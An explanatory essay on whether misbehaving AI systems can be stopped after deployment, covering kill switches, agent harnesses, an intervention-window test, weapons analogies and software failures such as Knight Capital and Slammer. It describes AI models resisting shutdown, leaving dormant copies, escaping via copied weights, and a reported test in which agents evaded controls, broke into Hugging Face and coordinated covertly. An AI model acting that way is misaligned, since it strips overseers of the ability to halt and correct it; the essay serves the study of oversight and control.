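# Whether misbehaving AI systems can be stopped after deployment

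## What it means to stop an AI system that is already running

A deployed AI system is one already in use for real work, such as a chatbot that answers the public, a coding assistant with access to a company's files, or a program that books travel and sends messages for its owner. Such a system may deceive its users, help criminals, break into computers or continue a task after someone has told it to stop. The usual name for the remedy is a "kill switch", which *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* uses as a catch-all for any software or hardware guardrail that interrupts an AI system's unwanted actions. The term covers many methods, and whether one works depends on where the system runs, who holds copies of it, how fast it does harm and whether it interferes with the attempt to stop it.

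The public argument is between two views. One is that someone can simply switch the system off. Donald Trump seemed to hold a similar view when he said that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). The other is that nobody can stop the system once it is running. The Indian Express (2026) leans towards this view and reports, without giving a count, that most experts think AI kill switches impractical.

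A large AI model needs powerful computers and electricity for every word it produces, so whoever owns the computers keeps some control over it after deployment. This makes it different from a missile, which needs nothing more from the people who launched it and, in some cases, can't receive orders after launch. But cutting the power stops an AI system completely only if the whole system is in one place, and a model is a file that people can copy. Cutting the power is also enough only if the person who can do it knows when to, and if the harm ends when the system stops.

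### How a frontier model runs

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers adjusted during training. The file does nothing until the developer loads it onto specialised chips in a data centre and runs inference, the calculation that turns a user's text into the model's reply. Each running copy is called an instance, and a popular service may run thousands of instances from the same weights. A user's request goes over the network to whichever instance is free.

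A running AI system has no single plug to pull. According to The Indian Express, the machines stand in many data centres around the world, with backup systems that save the work when one of them fails. A technician who pulls a cable in one building therefore achieves little, but an operator can reach every instance the company runs by ordering the service to refuse all requests for the model. The backups are only weak evidence that a system can't be stopped, because engineers build them for power cuts and broken hardware, and the operator controls them too. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public service already has ways to take a model down.

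An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can act on computers as well as answer questions. Stopping an agent is more complicated because it has two parts that often run in different places. The model runs in the data centre, while a second program, called the harness, may run on the customer's machine. The harness sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model returns an instruction, such as to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the instruction and sends the result back to the model, which returns the next instruction, until the task ends.

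In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues from this arrangement that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. A harness can be as small as 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, he says, and if OpenAI cuts it off, it can switch to Anthropic, then to a cloud company, then to a model from abroad. He is right that cutting off one model may not end an agent. But a harness can do nothing without a model, and every company that hosts a model can refuse the requests. His conclusion therefore holds only if some host will not cooperate or cannot recognise the agent, or if the agent's owner privately runs a copy of some model's weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more carefully that stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the other parts depend on it or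 someone can interrupt them as well.

### What "stop" can mean

People who say that they have stopped an AI system may have done any of several things, and each leaves something running or standing.

| What someone stops | How | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's task | End the session or the agent's program | Other agents, and any programs this one has started |
| One customer's access | Suspend the account and cancel its keys | The customer's harness, which can call another company's model |
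| All inference | Refuse every request, or shut down the servers | Commands already sent to customers' machines |
| A model | Withdraw it from service | Its weights in storage, and the developer's other models |
| The weights | Delete every stored copy | Copies that the developer does not know of or cannot reach |
| The effects | Restore data, replace stolen passwords | Whatever nobody can restore, such as a leaked secret |

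Companies already offer several ways to stop a running AI system. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that developers and cloud companies can apply while a model runs, describes an off-switch as four procedures: slowing access, suspending one customer, retiring a model version on a published timetable, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. None of these deletes the model's weights or repairs damage, and retiring a version with notice to customers is not an emergency measure. The software company MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which, according to Scribner, can halt a single request, a session, an agent, or a whole company account. It acts on an agent's requests and credentials, and the model keeps running for everyone else.

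OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026, can complete one kind of stop while leaving the next still to be done. It tracks the jobs that use models across the company's research computers, such as training runs and evaluations, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. A researcher's job registers and receives an identifying number. When the job requests output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model on the chips) checks that number with the central service. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system marks the number as stopped, and the engine refuses the next request it checks. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engine briefly relies on stored permissions instead of checking every request.

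The job's own code, however, keeps running. Suppose that before the stop, the model had written and started a small program that copies files to an outside server. The program needs no further output from the model, so it keeps copying files even though OpenAI's system has worked as designed. Someone now has to find the program and end it, which does not bring back the files already sent. The same model also goes on serving other jobs throughout. Raj explains that the design has a good reason behind it, because research code is scattered and changes often, whereas requests for model output pass through a few uniform points where a check is hard to miss. The system is a strong control over those requests, but it does not control code that is already running.

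### The window test

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that a developer uses inside its own company. Under its definition, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The paper also finds that delay can make an otherwise valid control useless. The same test can be applied to any deployed system by asking whether people can stop it in time to prevent serious harm.

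The intervention window is the time from the start of misbehaviour to the point after which stopping it no longer prevents the serious harm. The response time is the time people and their tools need to notice the misbehaviour, decide to stop it, act, and confirm that it has stopped. Stopping works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to confirm < intervention window.

Stopping a running AI system takes time to detect the misbehaviour, time to decide what to do and time to act, but announcements tend to report only one of these. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds is the time to act. Scribner reports a separate rule at the same company, under which staff who receive an alert about an agent must pause its activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A responder who used the full 30 minutes and then took 35 seconds to act would spend about 98 per cent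 of that time deciding. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero, which OpenAI says it is working on, would hardly change the total. Neither figure includes the time between the start of the misbehaviour and the alert.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made much the same complaint about another product in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He thinks the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, knowing it in time, and proving afterwards what it did. The decision to stop a system is also difficult because people may have to make it before they have all the information, as Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley notes in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* Setting a condition in advance that triggers the stop saves the time needed to convene a meeting, but it causes more false alarms.

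The test deliberately counts confirmation as part of stopping a system, because a first attempt can miss an instance or a background program, and a team may discover this too late to prevent the harm. This makes the test stricter than one that counts only the time until the action takes effect, which is when the harm ends.

The window also depends on the harm. An agent that deletes a database may leave its operators seconds to act, while one that collects passwords for a later break-in may leave them days, if they notice. Usually nobody knows the length beforehand, so the test is better for comparing systems and examining past incidents than for making guarantees.

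Stopping a running AI system can come too late in two ways. First, the system may already have done harm that nobody can undo, such as causing a death, sending a payment that can't be recovered, or putting a secret on public websites. Stopping it may still prevent further harm. Second, its weights, or a self-spreading program it has written, may be running on a stranger's computer that nobody in charge can reach, so switching off the original doesn't end the activity. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gives the example of a computer worm, whose copies defenders would have to interrupt simultaneously, device by device. A worm needs only ordinary machines, a copied harness needs access to a model, and a copy of a frontier model's weights needs expensive chips, which narrows the search for it.

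An operator who switches off an agent after it wipes a disk has acted too late to save the disk but has not lost control of the agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the much more demanding definition of loss of control from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

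### Why some systems are hard to unplug

Officials at the British foreign ministry once asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. His answer became an essay, *Can't we just unplug it?*, about what makes any system, natural or artificial, hard to switch off, which he calls "un-unpluggability". He leaves aside whether an AI system would want to avoid shutdown. He finds six properties, most of which lengthen or shorten a particular term in the window test.

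Rapidity shortens the time available to stop a system, so a person with full access to the switch may still be too slow. Imperceptibility lengthens the time people take to notice a problem, and Sourbut means two things by it: people may fail to see a system growing powerful, or they may see its power but miss that it is heading somewhere harmful. Robustness lengthens the time needed to act, because defenders must find and disable every redundant part. Dependence slows the decision. When a hospital or a bank relies on a system, switching it off hurts people who did nothing wrong, and those people have reasons to resist. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" is that intends to do the unplugging. Defence covers anything that a system, or someone on its behalf, can use against those who try to stop it, from hacking to propaganda to legal protection. Expansionism is replication and growth. Sourbut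 singles it out because it tends to bring the other properties with it, since something that doubles repeatedly goes unnoticed while it is small and then grows too fast to catch.

Sourbut argues that any one of these can be enough. That is true at the extremes, but the six do not fail in the same way. People can still switch off a system whose only protection is their dependence on it, if they accept the consequences, but that willingness does not help them find a system that has copied itself onto unknown machines. Sourbut expects dependence, both emotional and economic, to become a problem first. Papernot agrees at least about economic dependence, since the more daily life relies on AI, the more legitimate work a cut in computing power would also stop.

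Sourbut's timing for the other properties, imperceptibility, defence and expansionism, looks less secure. He thought they were more likely to arrive after "situationally-aware AGI", meaning AI of general human-level ability that understands its own circumstances. In 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express reports that they exchanged information over improvised message boards. This suggests that cruder forms of these properties can appear earlier than Sourbut supposed, though it falls well short of a system that defends itself or spreads.

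### Three cases

Whether people can stop a misbehaving AI system depends on who controls the computers it runs on and how the model responds to the attempt.

A hosted model runs only on computers that its developer or the developer's cloud partners control, so stopping it comes closest to pulling a plug. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise calls shutdown relatively straightforward technically as long as the systems stay inside data centres, and lists preventing their spread as a separate task. The remaining difficulties are mostly noticing that a system needs to be stopped, deciding to stop it, and cleaning up whatever an agent has left on other people's machines.

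If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, or a thief steals them, the developer can withdraw its own service but the other copies will keep running. Each holder can stop the copy they control, but nobody can stop them all, and Vermeer calls a worldwide shutdown almost impossible. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist in Canberra cited by NDTV, similarly distinguishes a centralised system wholly under its operator's control, where he says an emergency stop is possible in theory and practice, from decentralised systems with permission to act on other software and machines.

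The remaining case is a model that interferes with its own shutdown, which can happen on the developer's computers or on someone else's. Gruetzemacher explains that this case needs separate treatment because such a model can adapt to attempts to stop it. When people lose control by accident, for instance because many agents interact faster than people can follow, an automatic circuit breaker may be enough, since the trouble ends when the connection is cut. A model that resists shutdown might leave dormant copies behind and start again when people relax the restrictions. This makes every step of the response harder, perhaps most of all confirming that it worked. His proposed scheme is untested in a real emergency because the catastrophes it is meant for have not happened.

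Researchers in AI control, a branch of safety research, assume as a precaution that a model may be working against its developer, and look for safeguards that would prevent serious harm even then. Stopping matters in this work because a monitor that catches such a model taking a harmful action prevents harm only if a person or an automatic mechanism can halt the model before the action takes effect.

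## Weapons that can and cannot be recalled, and the comparison with AI

The fear that a machine will finish its work before anyone can stop it is much older than today's AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article that in places could be about the agents of 2026. He was thinking partly of weapons, and people who believe that a deployed AI system can't be recalled still compare it with a launched missile. The comparison is worth taking literally because weapons differ a good deal in whether anyone can stop them after release, often for reasons people don't expect.

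### Wiener's argument

Wiener entirely rejects the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. As a counterexample, he describes a checkers program whose author did not fully control how it played. The program reviews its past games, works out which features of a position went with winning, and changes the weight it gives to each. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could clearly beat their programmers, using tactics that nobody had foreseen.

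Speed adds to the difficulty, even if the machine is no cleverer than its makers. Machines do a limited range of tasks far faster than people, so people may not understand how a machine did something until long after it has finished. Wiener grants that we may be able to understand any machine eventually, but he worries that our criticism will come too late to prevent what the machine does.

Wiener then argues that a person at the switch needs information, because human control works by feedback, in which someone sees what is happening, corrects it and looks again. He compares an operator without information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. The operator may have a working switch and still not know, until too late, that it is time to use it. In the terms of the window test, the time it takes to notice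 a problem can use up the whole window.

Two of Wiener's examples show how this happens. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and is close to drowning when his master comes home. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the charm that stops the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. In the other example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. The factory isn't especially fast, and the owner could have closed it on any day of those six months.

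Wiener concludes that if we use a machine that we can't effectively interfere with once it has started, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene in time, then we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He does not claim that every machine is like this. He also treats speed and irrevocability as one problem, though they don't always occur together. The bottle factory is slow and its owner can stop it, but he can't unmake the bottles. A long-range missile is in flight long enough for people to confer briefly, but nobody can call it back.

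### Bombers, mines and loitering munitions

A bomber is the easiest weapon to recall, since it has a crew, a radio and hours of flight ahead of it. Under the American "fail-safe" procedure of the Cold War, bombers flew to a point outside enemy territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on, so a bomber with a broken radio would turn back too. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that aircraft still cannot launch a nuclear weapon without authorisation. But once the crew has dropped a bomb or fired a cruise missile, recalling the bomber does not stop that weapon.

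Sea mines have no crew and usually no radio link, so the law requires them to disarm themselves. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine contact mines forbids navies to lay drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A moored mine has to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. Nobody needs to notice a problem, decide to act or send a signal, because the builder has put the stop into the mine beforehand. However, a drifting mine may stay live for up to an hour, and the rule only helps if the builder has followed it.

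A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead, which circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target. Some models let the operator break off the attack during the final dive. Doing so requires a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, so the designers must also decide what the munition does when the link fails.

The fail-safe bomber turns back and the drifting mine becomes harmless if nobody acts to keep them going. An AI company can build in a similar default by giving an agent credentials that expire after an hour unless somebody renews them. A forgotten agent then loses its access even if nobody notices it. But legitimate work also stops when the renewal fails.

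### Why nobody can stop a nuclear missile in flight

The Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile, leaves its silo about a minute after the crew turn their keys (National Park Service, *The Minuteman Missile*). It reaches its target about half an hour later, according to the National Park Service's account of a launch. Its engines burn for only a small part of the flight. After that, only gravity and, during re-entry, air friction act on the missile, which is why it is called "ballistic" (National Park Service, *History of Minuteman Missile Sites*).

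A missile can't turn back once its engines are spent, so stopping it means destroying it or disarming its warhead. A radio signal could reach it for most of the flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) divides the flight into about five minutes under power, 20 to 25 minutes on an arc through space, and about one minute of re-entry and descent, when hot ionised gas around the warhead blocks radio for much of the time. Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, want the United States to add an abort signal, and they report that it still has none.

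Test missiles carry explosives on the airframe that a range safety officer can set off by radio to destroy the missile if it leaves its course. Armed missiles lack this equipment. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel mentions a test of the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, in which the officer was within seconds of destroying it.

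An official reason why the missiles can't be recalled is hard to find. Frankel searched the archives of the US Air Force and several defence contractors and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the question. The closest thing to an explanation is a remark by General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command responsible for the missiles. Power objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon. The remark is second-hand, as Allen and Levin take it from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. Schlosser adds that SAC feared the Soviets would find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight. If this is right, the missiles' owners chose to make them impossible to recall because they judged the risk of an enemy misusing the stop signal to be worse than the risk of a launch they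 couldn't take back.

This choice is hard to reconcile with a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised that after an accidental or unauthorised launch it would "immediately make every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel points out that diplomats and arms-control specialists paid little attention to this clause, and that the American government never deployed anything that could carry it out against a missile in flight.

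Frankel's proposal follows nearly the same steps as stopping an AI system. Satellites or radar detect the launch and alert a control centre, where the people with authority to launch determine whether this one was authorised. If it wasn't, a satellite relays a destruct code to the missile while the country that launched it informs the others. Frankel calculates that a transmitter of at most 12 watts would be enough, and he expects the main costs to be the satellites and the changes to the warheads' re-entry vehicles.

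Someone other than the person who ordered a stop may need proof that it worked, and this is hard to provide for a missile. The cheapest method would be a signal that disarms the warhead, but the country in its path could not tell whether the signal had worked and might retaliate before the missile arrived. A conventional explosion could be faked. Frankel therefore considers detonating the warhead in space with a very low nuclear yield, so that X-ray detectors could verify its destruction.

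His reply to Power's kind of objection has two parts. The first concerns guessing. The destruct code would be a random string of 32 binary digits, which allows N = 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. If the missile accepts only n attempts, an enemy's chance of hitting the right code is

n / N = 100 / 4.3 billion ≈ 1 in 43 million

for 100 attempts. The second part concerns spies, who have no need to guess. Frankel would divide the codes among several centres and add a "disable" code, with which commanders could switch off the destruct circuit for good once they had irrevocably decided to launch. An enemy who had stolen the destruct code would then find it useless against a deliberate attack, while an accidental launch would remain stoppable.

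That answers a good part of the objection, though Frankel concedes that no general principle can eliminate the risk of espionage. Another drawback he raises is that a leader who can still abort has about 20 more minutes to assess a warning of attack, which makes launching on a warning more credible and, some would say, more tempting. Frankel thinks a president is unlikely to "play chicken" in this way. An AI company could face the same temptation, and might release a model sooner because it trusts that it can withdraw it.

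### Locks that work before launch

Nuclear powers have focused on preventing a wrong launch. The best-known device for this is the permissive action link, an electronic lock on the weapon that opens only with a closely held code. Frankel describes the lock as separating possession of a weapon from permission to use it, so a soldier or thief who has the bomb still needs the code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons overseas in the 1960s, but in 1990 thousands of weapons on its naval vessels still had none. According to War on the Rocks, missiles in silos and on submarines are unlocked before launch, so the lock cannot stop a missile that is already in the air.

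Another safeguard at the same stage was that a Minuteman crew's command needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post before the missiles would launch, according to the National Park Service. When the order is genuine, however, the military command centre puts the authentication and unlock codes in the launch order itself and sends it straight to the crews, according to *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020). Blair writes that the system's purpose was to "speedily enable, not block" the use of the weapons.

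Critics disagree about how much protection this gives. In an exchange published by the Arms Control Association, von Hippel complains that there are several redundant ways to make sure the missiles launch when ordered, but no system to deal with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. His opponents reply that he offers no evidence. He seems too harsh about the period before launch, given the codes and the second vote, but he is right about the half-hour after it.

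The equivalent for AI is a developer's decision whether to publish a model's weights. The developer can test the model for as long as it likes before publishing, but can't take the weights back from people who have downloaded them.

### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose their own targets are a closer comparison to AI. The main American policy on them is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

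The directive contains several rules about stopping:

- The department must design its military AI so that people can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", and so that the systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and must receive transparent feedback on the system's status.
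- A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.
- Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

These rules cover more than an off switch. Feedback on status gives the operator something to act on, which Wiener's patient with ataxia lacked, and the limits on time and area resemble a mine that disarms itself. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required procedures for deactivation.

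They still do not guarantee that a person can call off every attack. The directive has a separate category for "operator-supervised" weapons, which let an operator intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but an autonomous weapon need not belong to it. The directive also accepts "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target by themselves. The safeguard for these comes before firing, when the crew must use tactics that make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the targets they have selected. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the 2012 version, explains that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", contrary to common belief.

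The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles or autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so it leaves out the military systems most like an AI agent that breaks into computers. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, although the agency has been actively involved in using armed drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which also removes the check on rapid reprogramming.

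The policy may soon change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised American targeting doctrine that refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Spanish version of the report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. A person who monitors actions instead of starting them has to notice a fault before responding to it, and Wiener expected people to be too slow at this.

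### Where the missile comparison fails and where it holds

Four questions separate these weapons from one another and from an AI model.

| | Does it depend on its owner after release? | Can the owner's signal reach it? | Can it multiply? | Can the owner change it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber under fail-safe rules | Yes, it needs an order to go on | Yes, by radio | No | Yes, with new orders |
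| Nuclear missile in flight | No | No, it has no receiver for an abort signal | No | No |
| Drifting sea mine | No | Usually not, but it disarms itself | No | No |
| Loitering munition with an abort command | Only for the command | Yes, while the link holds | No | Yes, until it strikes |
| Hosted model | Yes, for every word it produces | Yes, the operator can refuse every request | Only if its weights get out | Yes, with another version |
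| Model whose weights others hold | No, it runs on the holder's computers | No | Yes, anyone who has the file can copy it | No, only the holder can |

A hosted model differs from the missile in nearly every respect. It needs its owner's computers the whole time it runs, so the owner can stop it by shutting them off. The owner can also replace the model with another version overnight, which nobody can do to a missile in the air.

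Missiles and AI agents also differ in how much time people have to stop them. A missile's flight lasts half an hour, which is as long as OpenAI gives its staff to identify a false alarm about an agent. People who launched a missile by mistake might well have time to notice and decide, but they have no signal to send. The operators of a hosted agent can send a signal, but they may not have time, since an agent can delete a database in seconds. More powerful switches would help with the missile, but faster detection and limits set in advance would usually help more with the agent.

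Fear of sabotage kept abort signals off missiles, but it gives AI companies a much weaker reason to leave out an off-switch. Anyone who steals the credentials for the switch can shut down a service that hospitals or banks depend on, so the company has to protect it. But after a false stop the company can normally restart the service, whereas a nuclear commander could lose the whole deterrent in the middle of a war.

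The comparison does hold for an action that an agent has already completed, such as an irreversible payment, and for a program that the agent has left running on a machine its operator can't reach.

The comparison also holds, with a qualification, for weights that others have copied. A missile is aimed at a particular target and reaches it in half an hour, whereas a file of weights does no harm until someone runs it for a harmful purpose, and it may stay in circulation for years while its holders copy and alter it. Publishing weights is more like handing out equipment than firing a missile, because the outcome depends on what many other people do with it. People trying to prevent a particular harm may therefore have far more time, but they may also have to look for it in far more places.

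None of these weapons interferes with attempts to stop it. The directive's safeguards against tampering concern outsiders, and Frankel's codes protect the missile from enemies and spies. Military experience therefore offers little guidance on AI models that interfere with their own shutdown.

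## Trading failures and computer worms that outran human response

Wiener feared that people would understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. This has since happened several times with ordinary software, and two failures on American financial markets and two computer worms are among the best-documented cases. The programs were simple and did nothing to resist being stopped, so they show how much trouble speed alone can cause.

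### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

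The fault was in a router, a program that took a customer's order (the "parent" order) and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight stopped using one of the router's routines, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to determine when the parent order was filled and it should stop sending child orders. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

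In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, those seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

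The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and now had to buy. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

Nobody can review 1,500 trades a second, but the failure lasted 45 minutes, which was plenty of time to disconnect a server. Knight also had a warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any damage.

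After the opening, senior staff saw large positions piling up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions had come from.

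They then had to decide what to do without a procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, not knowing that the flag would start Power Peg in the previous version. Power Peg then ran on those servers too, and the problem got worse.

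Knight owned every machine involved and could have stopped the router at any point, though this would also have stopped its customers' legitimate orders. An automatic check would have helped more than a faster response by engineers. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight did have a control on prices, but it couldn't detect an excessive number of normally priced orders, and it did not apply to these 212 orders anyway. One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies if they lost too much. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

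### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Exchanges use automatic trading halts, or circuit breakers, to stop software that is moving too fast. A halt suspends trading when prices move in a way that the exchange has defined as dangerous, without anyone having to decide at the time. A very short halt came at the bottom of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures.

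That afternoon, in an already falling market, a large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes, though the same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

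High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the selling for about nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their trades added to the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. For the next minute and a half, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves because there were too few other buyers. The algorithm used trading volume as a measure of how much more the market could take, but much of that volume came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

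According to the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number waiting at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said the market reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

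During the pause, the market was in what the exchange calls a "reserve" state. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The main purpose of such a pause is to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. A pause gives buyers time to arrive before the next sale.

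The selling algorithm kept running and sold into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange's five-second pause therefore stopped the fall without anyone having to stop, repair or even identify the program. This was possible because the damage came from many programs reacting to one another, which they could do only through trades that the exchange carried out. The same pause would have done much less for Knight, whose router would have resumed its unwanted orders when trading restarted.

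The pause probably helped prices recover, but a single event can't show how much. In the SEC's slides from that month (SEC, 2010), the rebound starts at the pause, and the timing fits to the second. However, a pause triggered by an extreme fall will often come near the bottom, and prices might have recovered without it.

Regulators at the time also saw limits to pauses. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. After such an event, traders still have a real reason to sell when the market reopens. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in individual shares, but the other exchanges did not, and regulators thought this mismatch made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

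The operator of a hosted AI model could pause an agent in much the same way, by withholding the model's replies while people check what the agent is doing. Unlike a market, an agent with a harmful task won't correct itself while it waits, so the pause has to last until somebody works out what is wrong.

### Slammer and the arithmetic of doubling

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which the company had released a fix the previous year. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90 per cent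 of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

Growth by doubling follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d),

where N₀ is the number of infected machines at the start, t the time that has passed and d the doubling time. Starting from one machine, 16 doublings give 65,536 infected machines, and 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings. At 8.5 seconds each, that is 138 seconds. With the margin of error in the doubling time, the answer lies between about two minutes and just over two and a half.

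The formula also shows why early detection gains so little time. The worm would need about 81 seconds to infect the first 750 machines, or 1 per cent of the total. A defender who noticed it then would have only 57 seconds before it infected the rest.

The real worm was slower for two reasons. First, it picked its targets at random, so as it spread, a growing share of its attempts went to machines it had already infected. Such growth follows a logistic curve, which starts out like the doubling formula and then flattens. With the same doubling time and one machine at the start, the logistic curve reaches 90 per cent after about 165 seconds. Second, the worm overloaded the networks it travelled on. After about three minutes it was making more than 55 million attempts a second across the internet, and many infected machines were competing for the same connections.

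Slammer spread quickly because it was small. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm was 376 bytes long and fit into a single packet of data, so an infected machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed without waiting for replies. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, and the number of machines it had infected doubled only about every 37 minutes.

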